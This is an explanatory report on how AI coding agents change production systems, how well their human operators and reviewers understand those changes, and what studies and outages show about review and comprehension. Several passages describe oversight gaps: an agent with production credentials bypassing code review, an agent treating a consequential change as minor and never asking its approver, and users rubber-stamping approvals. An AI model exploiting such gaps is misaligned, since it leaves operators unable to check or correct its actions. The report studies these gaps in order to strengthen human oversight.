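# Human verification and accountability for AI-made changes to systems their operators do not fully understand

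## How an AI-made change reaches a running system

Software in use usually keeps changing as people fix faults, add functions and replace old or unsafe parts. A large online service may take in many such changes a day. For most of software's history, a programmer wrote each change, and in careful teams a colleague read it. Coding agents now write a growing share of these changes. A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop, planning, editing files, and running commands and tests until it judges the task done.

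An operator here is the person or team that runs a system and is accountable for how it works, whether or not they built it. Operators can now deploy a change that nobody on the team wrote, that nobody has read closely, and that perhaps nobody on the team could have written. The extreme case is the high-autonomy change, which an agent plans and carries out without anyone inspecting its steps, and which takes effect after a brief human approval or none. Whether such a change is ever justified, and what the people involved need to understand, depends a good deal on the stage at which they encounter it.

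### One change, from request to production

*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) works through an invented but ordinary example. Kainan and Hershman both work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing programs. In the example, an organisation wants to limit how often a client can send orders to its server. Someone files a task in the team's list of work. Someone then asks an agent to limit the rate of orders, check the team's guidelines, and add a "token bucket". A token bucket is a counter that refills at a steady pace. Each order spends one token, and when the bucket is empty the server rejects the next order.

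The agent first makes a plan. Some products show the person the plan and wait for corrections, while others show it without waiting. Then the agent works on a copy of the source code, the text from which the program is made. In the example, it reads existing files, calls a tool that lists the server's addresses, and writes a new file containing the limiter. Agents also run commands, for instance to install a component or to start the program and see whether it works. Edits end up in the code, where anyone can look at them later, but the effects of a command may not appear there.

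When the edits are complete, someone saves them as a commit, a labelled set of changes in the repository that holds the team's code and its history. Programmers inspect a commit as a "diff", which shows the lines it adds and removes. Kainan and Hershman's commit comes from three agent sessions totalling just under twenty minutes.

The next step is to run tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and compare the output with what the test's writer expected. Many teams run them automatically on every commit. A test for the limiter might send a hundred orders in one second and check that the server refuses most of them. If the limit is so low that it also turns away an honest wholesaler on a busy Monday, the tests will reveal this only if whoever wrote them, often the agent itself, thought of that case.

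In code review, a person reads the diff and accepts it, rejects it or asks questions. If the reviewer accepts the change, someone merges it into the main branch, the shared version of the code that the whole team builds on. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, lets a team protect that branch so that nobody can merge until a review or a required test has passed.

A merged change goes through three more steps before it affects users. A build turns the source code into a package that a machine can run, a release marks the package as ready for use, and deployment installs it on the machines that serve real users. Engineers call those machines, and the data on them, "production". At each step, a team can set a gate that stops any change without the required approvals or records.

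After deployment, the team monitors the running system by collecting measurements, such as response times, error counts or orders per minute, and raising an alarm when they look wrong. To limit the harm from a mistake, the team can release the new version to a small share of users first, which is called a staged rollout. It can also use a feature flag, which lets engineers switch the new function on or off without deploying again. If the limiter malfunctions, they can roll back, returning the system to its state before the change. *Owning Code in the Age of AI*, an essay on the Mozilla.ai blog, argues that much of the safety must come from this last stage, because people can no longer reason closely about every line. Even in so small a case, though, rollback restores only the old program and does not recover the orders the server refused in the meantime.

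### Writing, merging and acting on a live system

People who call an agent "autonomous" may mean that it can write a change, merge it, or act directly on a production system. These powers carry very different risks.

An agent that can only write produces a proposal, and the order server runs as before until a person merges and deploys the proposal. This is the mildest of the powers, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving a trace in the resulting code. They therefore treat code review as a separate check from action approval, in which the agent stops to ask whether it may run a command or open a file, and a person permits or refuses it.

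An agent with permission to merge decides what enters the shared version. If a person starts each deployment, they have one more chance to review the change before it reaches customers. But many teams deploy every merge automatically, so an agent that can merge can, in practice, change what customers get.

An agent that holds production credentials can bypass code review. It can alter a database, change a setting or restart a server with a single command, and reviewers have no commit to read or merge to block. Reverting to the old code also does not restore a deleted record.

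*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out, which in an AI agent depends heavily on its tools. Autonomy is the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unattended. In these terms, writing a change, merging it and acting on production are degrees of agency. How often the agent must involve a person is a matter of autonomy, which Feng and colleagues argue developers can set deliberately, for example by requiring even a very capable model to ask before each step.

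### Five roles for the person

Scales of this sort are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the scale of Feng and colleagues, traces the idea to the ten levels Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work, and compares it with the levels the engineering body SAE uses for driverless cars. Feng and colleagues base their scale on the role left to the user.

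| Level | User's role | What the user does | Control the user keeps | High autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | Full control of the work | No |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and tasks with the agent | Can edit the plan and take over at any time | No |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over | Usually not |
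| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies passwords, signs off consequential actions | Can approve or refuse when the agent asks | Yes, unless someone inspects the work before it takes effect |
| 5 | Observer | Watches a log of activity | An emergency off-switch | Yes, with the same exception |

The last column applies the definition of a high-autonomy change given above and is not part of the original scheme. It includes an exception because Feng and colleagues classify agents by design, whereas whether a change is high-autonomy depends on what people did in that particular case. If a level 5 agent writes the order limiter overnight and an engineer spends the next morning going through it before merging, the change is not high-autonomy. A level 2 tool can produce a high-autonomy change if its user accepts the plan and every edit unread.

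Levels 4 and 5 belong together because, as Feng and colleagues observe, an agent that needs approval and one that does not pose similar risks if a user can unlock a risky result with a simple approval. They leave open how to keep a disengaged user at level 4 from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can reliably tell which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about. In the example, the agent might treat a change to the number of orders per minute as minor and never send it to the approver.

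Feng and colleagues use "operator" for a user at level 1, who drives the whole workflow. The sense used here is much broader and can include a team that never spoke to the agent and learns of the limiter only when customers complain. Neither sense refers to OpenAI's product Operator, which Feng and colleagues place at level 2. They also count any entity that issues the initial request as a "user", whether human or AI. One agent may therefore be another's approver, and a change can pass through an approval without any person having seen it.

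### How common the practice is

AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Pichai, the company's chief executive, describing the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". So engineers approved all of this code, but nobody outside Google can tell from the percentage how long they spent reviewing it.

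Pichai has since given up on the measure, calling it "meaningless" in October 2026 because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He preferred two other figures. In the four weeks after the launch of Argon, Google's newest Gemini model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rolled back about a third fewer. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* cautions that these figures do not show how much of the improvement is due to AI, or whether it will last. Engineers also roll back a change only if they notice a fault in it, and four weeks is a short time to notice one.

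Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model, Claude, was writing more than 80% of its merged code by May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that the company admits lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity.

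A later Anthropic figure covers research, of which code is only one part. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), published in September, reports the company's figure for August. Anthropic's own post on the measure put the share at under 1% in February and noted that the company had used its own models to make the ratings. But METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had access to Anthropic's staff and data from August to late October and found that researchers there still used the models mainly as assistants, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful from the published version.

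Outside the AI companies, the figures are lower and vary more. Wu and colleagues cite two surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, which found that 31% of developers used AI agents in 2025 and 59% did in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. In their own survey of 203 people in August and September 2026, which admitted only agent users, half used agents every day. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, whose respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. A study of GitHub code in *Science*, described by Fortune (2026), found that AI had produced about 29% of American functions in the programming language Python. By June 2026, Anthropic's agent Claude Code accounted for 4.5% of all public commits on GitHub, according to The Next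 Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic also reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

These figures can't be compared directly because each company defines and reports its own measure, whether of new code, merged code, committed code or research work. Accounts of the same remark also differ. Fortune reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in April 2025 that AI generated about 30% of the company's code, while Kainan and Hershman report that he said 20% to 30% of the code in some of its repositories. EconoTimes concludes that no one has measured the industry-wide share. The figures do show a steep rise in AI authorship, but none of them measures the number of high-autonomy changes.

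### The people who may have to answer

If the order limiter turns away good customers for a week, five parties might have to explain themselves. The requester, who chose the task and worded the request, is closest to the work. The requester need not be a programmer. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, managers at Anthropic now make twice as many commits as before.

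The reviewer accepted the diff. Reviewers used to be able to ask the author what a strange line was for, but Kainan and Hershman stress that once an agent's session ends, there is no one left to ask. Their record format requires an accountable owner but not a reviewer, and in their sample record the same person fills both roles.

The operator has to keep the server running and may first hear of the token bucket when it fails. The requester, reviewer and operator are the same person in a small firm but may never have met in a large one.

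The manager who sets the pace in the example doesn't touch the code but still affects what everyone else can do. *Owning Code in the Age of AI* warns that the speed that makes AI valuable also creates pressure to ship faster than anyone can carefully review, until review becomes a formality. That pressure would fall on human review, which The Next Web reports has become the constraint on Anthropic's output. Anthropic's figures, as reported by Business Today, show that its agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A manager could see that waiting as waste, and the quickest way to reduce it is to have agents ask for input less often.

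The model's vendor comes last. Kainan and Hershman argue that a vendor can train a model toward safer behaviour but does not choose the tools, credentials or gates in any particular operator's system. They have a commercial interest in this argument, since JFrog's customers would buy the gates, but it is a fair description of most firms. It fits Google and Anthropic badly because each is both vendor and operator, and the most quoted adoption figures come from these two companies.

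Asking whether a human understands the order limiter is useful only if the question specifies who must understand what, and by when. The requester might need to know what a refused order costs the business, the reviewer how the counter behaves under load, and the operator how to switch the limiter off. Each might need to know this before the agent begins, before the merge, before deployment, or only by the time someone has to repair the damage.

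## What it means to understand a system, and what delegation does to it

Understanding a system, as the term is used here, means being able to explain what it does and why, judge whether a change to it is right, and repair it when it fails. A person can have any one of these abilities without the others, and delegation may weaken some more than others. People probably speak of them as one thing because programmers who wrote their systems by hand tended to pick up all three as they worked.

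### One changed number

Suppose a shop's payment service sends each charge to a bank and, if the charge does not go through, waits 30 seconds before trying again. Customers complain that checkout is slow, so someone asks a coding agent to speed it up. The agent cuts the wait to 2 seconds. The diff is one line, and the tests pass.

To explain this change, a person must know how the bank handles repeated charges as well as what the number controls. When the bank does not answer, the shop cannot tell whether the charge failed or it succeeded and the reply was lost. If it succeeded, a second request could charge the customer twice. To prevent this, the service attaches a label (an idempotency key) to each charge so that the bank can recognise and ignore a repeat. But this bank compares labels only with payments it has finished processing, which takes up to 20 seconds on a busy day. Whoever chose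 30 seconds knew this but never wrote it down, so a reader of the diff sees only that 30 was changed to 2.

Judging the change also takes some arithmetic. Suppose the bank's system fails for a few minutes and 3,000 charges pile up, each failing immediately and then waiting to retry. With a 30-second wait, the shop sends 100 requests a second. With a 2-second wait, it sends 1,500. If the bank can handle 500 a second, the old setting lets it recover and the new one keeps overloading it. Yet 2 seconds might be right for a different bank, or for a shop that loses half its customers while they wait. The right choice depends on facts about the bank, the traffic and the business, none of which are in the diff.

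Repair requires other kinds of understanding. When an alarm reports failed payments at three on a Sunday morning and the bank seems to be at fault, the engineer on call has to suspect a one-line change from Tuesday, find the setting, and know whether a new value takes effect without a restart. Restoring the old value of 30 doesn't clear the requests already waiting or refund anyone, so the engineer must also find the customers who paid twice. It also helps to know whom to call at the bank.

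An engineer who undoes every change made since the last night without problems may restore payments without learning why they stopped. A tester can soundly judge the change by sending ten thousand charges to a simulated bank that responds late and counting the duplicates, even if the tester cannot explain the count. The designer who chose the value of 30 could explain the count fully, but may have no password for the production system or may have left the company years ago.

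### Naur's theory of a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that losing such a designer does more damage than most managers suppose. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own knowledge of the program, and that the program's text is a by-product. He called this knowledge a theory, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has the theory of a thing can handle it intelligently and can also explain their actions, answer questions about them and defend them.

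According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can relate each part of it to the real-world matters it deals with, justify why each part is as it is, and respond well to requests for changes. Responding well depends on seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur believed that written rules could not capture how to recognize such resemblances, so he concluded that no document could hold the whole theory.

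He supported this with two cases. In the first, a group of programmers had written a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and a second group took it over to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from the first. Even so, it several times proposed patches that ignored what the existing design already offered and would have ruined its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once. The second case was a large system for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who had installed and maintained it for years found faults from what they already knew, with the annotated code at hand. Programmers at the sites that used it had documents and training, but kept running into trouble that the long-time programmers could easily clear up.

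Naur called a program alive while a team with its theory is in charge of it, and dead once that team breaks up, even if the program still runs. He thought that newcomers could acquire the theory by working closely with people who had it, much as one learns an instrument, but that nobody could rebuild it from documents alone. He suggested that a new team given a dead program might do better to discard the text and solve the problem afresh.

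In both cases, competent people with good documents made mistakes that the builders would not have made. Two anecdotes cannot prove impossibility, though, and new teams do take over orphaned code and keep it going, often with difficulty. The payment example suggests why such mistakes happen. One sentence about the bank's 20 seconds would have prevented the double charges, but someone would have had to foresee that a later reader would need that fact among the hundreds the designer knew.

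Naur assumed that writing a program puts its theory into somebody's head. With a high-autonomy change this may never happen, and a program built entirely this way could go into service without ever having been alive in Naur's sense. Kainan and Hershman worried that a reviewer has no one to ask once an agent's session ends. A new session can read the code and offer a reason for the 30 seconds, but if nobody recorded the reason, the answer is a guess from the same text the engineer has.

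### Comprehension debt and cognitive debt

Programmers have long used "technical debt" to describe the future work created by shortcuts in code. Several writers have extended the metaphor to people's understanding of the code. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) credits Jason Gorman with introducing "comprehension debt" for what builds up when a team produces code faster than it can understand it. The team must later spend time working out what the code does before it can safely debug or change it.

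The software engineer Addy Osmani made the term better known. His *Comprehension Debt* (2026) defines it as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any human understands. Ahmad defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its code and what it needs to know to maintain and change it. The two definitions can give very different totals. If the payment service includes ten thousand lines for formatting dates, which nobody has read and nobody will need to touch, all of them are debt under Osmani's definition and almost none are under Ahmad's. The single unexplained 30 adds almost nothing to the total under Osmani's definition but is serious under Ahmad's. Ahmad's definition is more useful for an operator and is the one used here, though it is harder to apply because a team often learns what it needed to know only when something breaks.

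Margaret-Anne Storey, who studies how people develop software, prefers the name "cognitive debt". Willison (2026), in *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt*, quotes her as saying that this debt is in the developers' brains. Even if an agent's code is easy to understand, she writes, the people involved may have lost track of what the program is for, how it carries out their intentions, or how to change it.

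Storey describes a team of students she coached who, by the seventh or eighth week, could not make even simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but when she questioned them further, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. She concluded that the theory of the system, in Naur's sense, had fragmented or vanished. The story is persuasive, but it is a single case reported by the coach, and the code may also have been messy. Willison, an experienced programmer, reports something similar about himself. He had been prompting an AI to build whole features without reviewing how they worked. The results were surprisingly good, but he began to get lost in his own projects and could no longer decide with confidence where to take them.

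Ahmad collected similar testimony in 621 diary entries from 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden, who worked in teams of four to six for eight weeks on an app that tracked moods and counted steps. Some pasted in code they did not understand and discovered the consequences only when they had to modify it in a later two-week stage. Others relied on the tools so steadily that they spent less and less time and effort reading documentation or working through errors by hand. Ahmad describes a loop in which students turn to AI because they lack knowledge, and then lack the knowledge to notice when its answer is wrong. The diaries show that the experience was common enough to form patterns, but they do not measure how much anyone understood, and the study had no comparison group without AI.

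Osmani regards comprehension debt as more dangerous than technical debt because it gives less warning. Messy code slows people down, and they complain. A team that has stopped understanding its code can still show clean files, passing tests and a rising count of merged changes. He adds that the usual remedies do not fully solve the problem, since people don't write tests for behaviour they haven't thought of. People also dispute whether this debt is worth taking on. Unlike a loan, it has no fixed amount or due date, and a team that never returns to a piece of code may never be harmed by not understanding it.

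### How well operators understood their systems before

Many organisations were already running programs whose authors had left, although the word "debt" suggests that teams once owed nothing. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language that dates from 1959, because a surge in unemployment claims was straining state systems some forty years old. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recalls designing an overcomplicated reporting system for a company that analysed school data. The system went down after he had left, during the week when schools count their enrolment.

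Microsoft has no such shortage of staff, yet its email and office service, Microsoft 365, failed for almost a day in November 2026. The cause was a fix the company had released in July for its gateway servers, through which users' traffic enters the service. The fix contained a silent defect, a fault that passes all the checks in place without visible symptoms. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whose account appears in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said that it ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm. Load tests had missed it because they used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more cores.

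According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), three ordinary conditions coincided on 12 November: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Microsoft Teams to the same gateways, and the North American peak. Lamanna instead attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated problem the day before. When servers locked up, the system moved their load to others, which then locked up too. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that more than 80% of the gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours.

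The outage began at 16:20 UTC. Microsoft took until 19:20 to establish that it was short of working servers rather than facing a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). The company's normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old, so engineers had to prepare an update that restored the earlier code. Each server then had to be taken out of service, restarted, patched, restarted again and returned to service. IBTimes UK reports that servers that came back too soon were overwhelmed again by the traffic waiting for them.

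The next afternoon, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. A contractor's technician had been installing a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the technician went ahead despite difficulties with the configuration, unaware of a defect in the main fibre line. This sent a flood of traffic through the backup copper line. Older equipment on the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, and the problem spread to 17 of the 22 regional control centres. As with the 2-second retry, individually harmless messages overwhelmed the equipment in bulk.

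Both failures followed a long record of success. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy as saying that the contractor had done the same work "thousands of times". WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) adds that 68 devices of the same model were already running, and that the contractor did not explain why this one caused such harm. Such a record is good evidence about conditions already encountered, but it gave no warning of the rare combination. Someone who could explain the system might have foreseen it, although nobody did in either case.

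The two organisations also show how weakly the ability to explain a failure can be related to the speed of repair. Blocking two sites steadied the aviation network, and flights resumed that evening, but two days later officials had not determined the root cause. Microsoft published an outline of the cause within four days and a fuller report within eight, yet needed nearly 24 hours to restore service.

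Nobody has reported a link between AI and either failure. El Cronista reports that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools in one case. For the aviation outage, Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* only that officials did not link it to the AI planning system the FAA had extended nationwide three days earlier. Woodruff accepts this, but argues that if careful people working in the old way could not foresee how their systems would behave, it is reckless to make many more changes to those systems with less reading. He concedes that he cannot point to an outage caused by AI-written code.

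The outages show that operators did not have a complete understanding for delegation to take away. The fair comparison is with the partial understanding they did have, which was very useful that week. Microsoft's engineers knew enough about the gateway to see which part of the code to put back, and someone at the aviation network worked out which two sites to block.

### Whether a team can understand what no member does

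No single person at Microsoft may have known about all of the July fix, the hardware in the test laboratory, the Teams traffic and the missing capacity, but the company as a whole might still have understood its gateway. Groups do comparable things every day. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how the navigation team of a US Navy ship finds its position. Some sailors take bearings on landmarks, another records them, and another draws the lines on a chart. Together they work out where the ship is, though no member does all of the work.

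A team can divide the three abilities in the same way. In the shop, the designer can explain the 30 seconds, the tester can judge a new value and the engineer on call can repair the damage. Each has only one ability, but the team has all three if the engineer knows whom to contact and can reach the designer. Navigators have fixed procedures for bringing every bearing to the chart, while software teams often rely on somebody remembering who knows what.

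Ahmad distinguishes knowledge silos, where someone on the team has the knowledge and others do not, from comprehension debt, where the whole team's combined knowledge falls short of what the system requires. The remedies differ, even though an engineer at three in the morning may not be able to tell which problem the team has. Better communication helps with silos, but it cannot supply a reason that nobody on the team ever knew, which may be what is missing after an agent has made the change.

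Institutions can at least come to understand a failure afterwards. Microsoft put its separate facts together within days of the outage. Understanding the aviation network's failure took longer, perhaps because different organisations owned its parts. L3Harris (2026), the contractor, announced on 30 November that it had worked with its hardware suppliers and the FAA to identify the cause. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reports that L3Harris said two types of router could not work together and that it had asked the manufacturer to change the software. The next day Bedford told Congress, "We had a bad installation", and Hewlett Packard Enterprise told the Associated Press that it had received no request for a software change, according to Travel Noire. Duffy then accused the contractor of withholding network logs, which the contractor denied.

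These accounts may not conflict, since an incompatibility and a bad installation could both have contributed. But an institution whose members cannot yet agree on an explanation, or on who has the logs, does not understand the event as an operator needs to, because it cannot say with confidence which change would prevent the next one. The FAA responded by turning off the suspect function on more than 60 other routers and halting further installations.

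### A quiz after an hour's work

The outages and the students' diaries don't show whether delegation reduces understanding or whether people who understand less are more inclined to delegate. Two experiments from 2026 assigned people at random. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 professional and freelance programmers who used Python every week but had never tried Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that juggle several jobs by switching between them while each one waits.

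Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two small tasks. They had to write a timer that counted seconds while other functions ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. All could consult instructions and the web. Half also had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the complete solution if asked. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. They knew about the quiz in advance but were told to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

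Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported Shen through its fellowship programme, gives average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15%, although the paper gives it as 17%. Anthropic's chart shows the group without AI nearer to 65%, which fits the smaller gap better. Either way, the difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one in a hundred trials. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

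The gap was widest in debugging, which means finding what is wrong in code and why, and narrowest in reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result is tentative, but their explanation is plausible. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and working through such errors teaches a person how Trio works. If this is right, an assistant that prevents errors also removes practice that people need for repairing systems at night.

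More than half of the participants had been coding for seven years or longer, although Anthropic describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI did better at every level of experience, so even experienced participants who used AI missed some of the new material.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

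| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
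| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The study cannot firmly support Osmani's conclusion that the way people use the tool, rather than the tool itself, destroys understanding. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish a causal link. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no better than people who pasted it, so typing alone did not seem to teach much.

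### Better code, less understanding

Participants in that study used the assistant through a chat window. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent, which is closer to the practice of letting AI change a system. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web version of a game like noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files directly and summarised its edits, which they could accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

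After at most 50 minutes, the students answered twelve questions about their own code without being able to look at it, except for snippets shown in some questions. The agent group had finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but it scored more than 0.8 of a standard deviation lower on the questions overall. The gap varied greatly by type of question.

| Question about the student's own code | With the agent | With the chatbot |
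|---|---|---|
| Which functions, page elements and style rules does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed in a given way? | 74% | 75% |

The largest gap is in recognising one's own code, but that tests memory as much as understanding, and an engineer at work would have the file open. The gap in explaining what a snippet is for is harder to dismiss, because the students had the snippet in front of them. But the groups did equally well on the type of question closest to judging a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves without learning the code. Either way, the result is a reason not to treat understanding as a single quantity that delegation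 lowers uniformly.

The students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, a task few of them had expected. They could all use the limited chatbot, but not the agent. The agent group scored slightly higher, but its members had started from more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues controlled for accuracy on the first task, the advantage reversed.

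A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows what lies behind this. It divides the agent's effect on the extension score, on a scale from 0 to 1, into parts. Starting from a better program added 0.177, understanding it less took away 0.204, and a remainder of 0.065 belonged to neither:

0.177 − 0.204 + 0.065 = 0.038

The total is too small to distinguish from zero. Without the head start, it would be about −0.14. So the agent gave students better code but left them less able to work with it, and over one short task the two effects roughly cancelled out. One assumption in the model is that comprehension itself helped with the extension. Students who understood more may also have been more skilled in ways the short background quiz did not measure, in which case 0.204 overstates the harm from understanding less.

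The agent group reported understanding its code less well, and in both groups students' ratings of their understanding rose and fell with their scores. The students still preferred the agent. Their ratings fit poorly with Osmani's claim that comprehension debt breeds false confidence, at least for people judging code they worked on an hour earlier. They don't affect his point about organisations, because a manager who counts merged changes never sees such ratings.

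### Whether asking for explanations restores understanding

If the harm comes from not having to think, an agent that explains its work might undo some of that harm, but the studies disagree. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the five people who combined generated code with explanations or follow-up questions did well. Ahmad's students reported that asking for explanations, or rewriting the AI's code until they understood it, kept them in control of their projects. But in the agent group of Balepur and colleagues, the six students who asked for explanations had the lowest average comprehension, 64%, against 74% for the nine who phrased their requests in terms of the code itself. The kind of explanation requested may matter, since the example given, "First, explain the whole project", is much less specific than asking why the wait is 30 seconds. Or perhaps the students who asked were already lost.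 In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, so none can separate the effect of an explanation from the kind of person who wants one.

Students who checked the agent's edits more carefully scored higher on comprehension. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%, while the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The more careful students had also scored higher on the background quiz. They still averaged less than the chatbot group, who had written their code themselves.

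Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session. Shen and Tamkin measured skill over about an hour and note that it ideally develops over months or years. Anthropic adds that nobody yet knows whether a quiz score on the day predicts later competence. The longest record is Ahmad's eight weeks of student diaries, and for experienced programmers there is only testimony such as Willison's. A professional who looks after one payment service for three years will see its faults repeatedly and might recover the theory of it by fixing them, unless an agent handles the faults too. Newer agents also write far more in one run than GPT-4.1 did in the students' game. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that require less human involvement to harm learning more, but their trial did not include one.

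## What reviewers catch when they read an agent's work

Someone who understands a system less after delegating work on it to an agent may still have to decide whether the agent's next change is right. Most teams make that decision in code review, where the reviewer has little to go on beyond passing tests and a change that usually looks finished.

### Reading code and permitting actions

A code reviewer examines a change that already exists, and can return to it later, show it to a colleague or run the code. Approving an agent's action requires predicting its effects. If an agent assigned to speed up checkout asks to run a script on the payments database, the approver has to work out what the script will do to the data, probably in the middle of another task.

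Many developers who carefully review their agents' code still approve some actions without close review. In their survey of 203 agent users, Wu and colleagues found that 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of this group, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share who often approved actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet or outside services.

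Knowing the risks did not seem to make respondents more careful. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. People who inspected diffs looked more closely at four of the seven action types, including destructive commands, perhaps because a diff gives them something concrete to check. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited their agents' actions, so in many teams a hasty approval may leave no record to examine later.

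These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance is sensible. Still, a team cannot assume that people who review code carefully are also watching the commands.

### Finding a fault that the tests miss

A silent defect passes all the checks in place, so a reviewer has to go looking for it. In the payment service, where an agent cut the wait before a retry from 30 seconds to 2, the reviewer would need to suspect that the shorter wait could cause a problem with the bank. They would then need to think of a case that could reveal it, such as a bank that takes 20 seconds to finish a payment, and run that case or trace it through the code. Finally, they would have to recognise that two charges on one customer's card mean the change is wrong. The defect gets through if the reviewer misses any of these steps. The one-line diff does what someone asked and passes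 the tests, so nothing in it prompts the reviewer to start looking.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers experienced in using agents, 12 of them at the large technology company where the researchers also worked. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers set limits for an agent before it began, drafted plans with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed what it produced. They talked most about the review. One said their understanding of an agent's code was "very surface level" because they had not created it. Another said a reviewer had to reread the whole change each time the agent fixed a problem, because it might have altered other places too.

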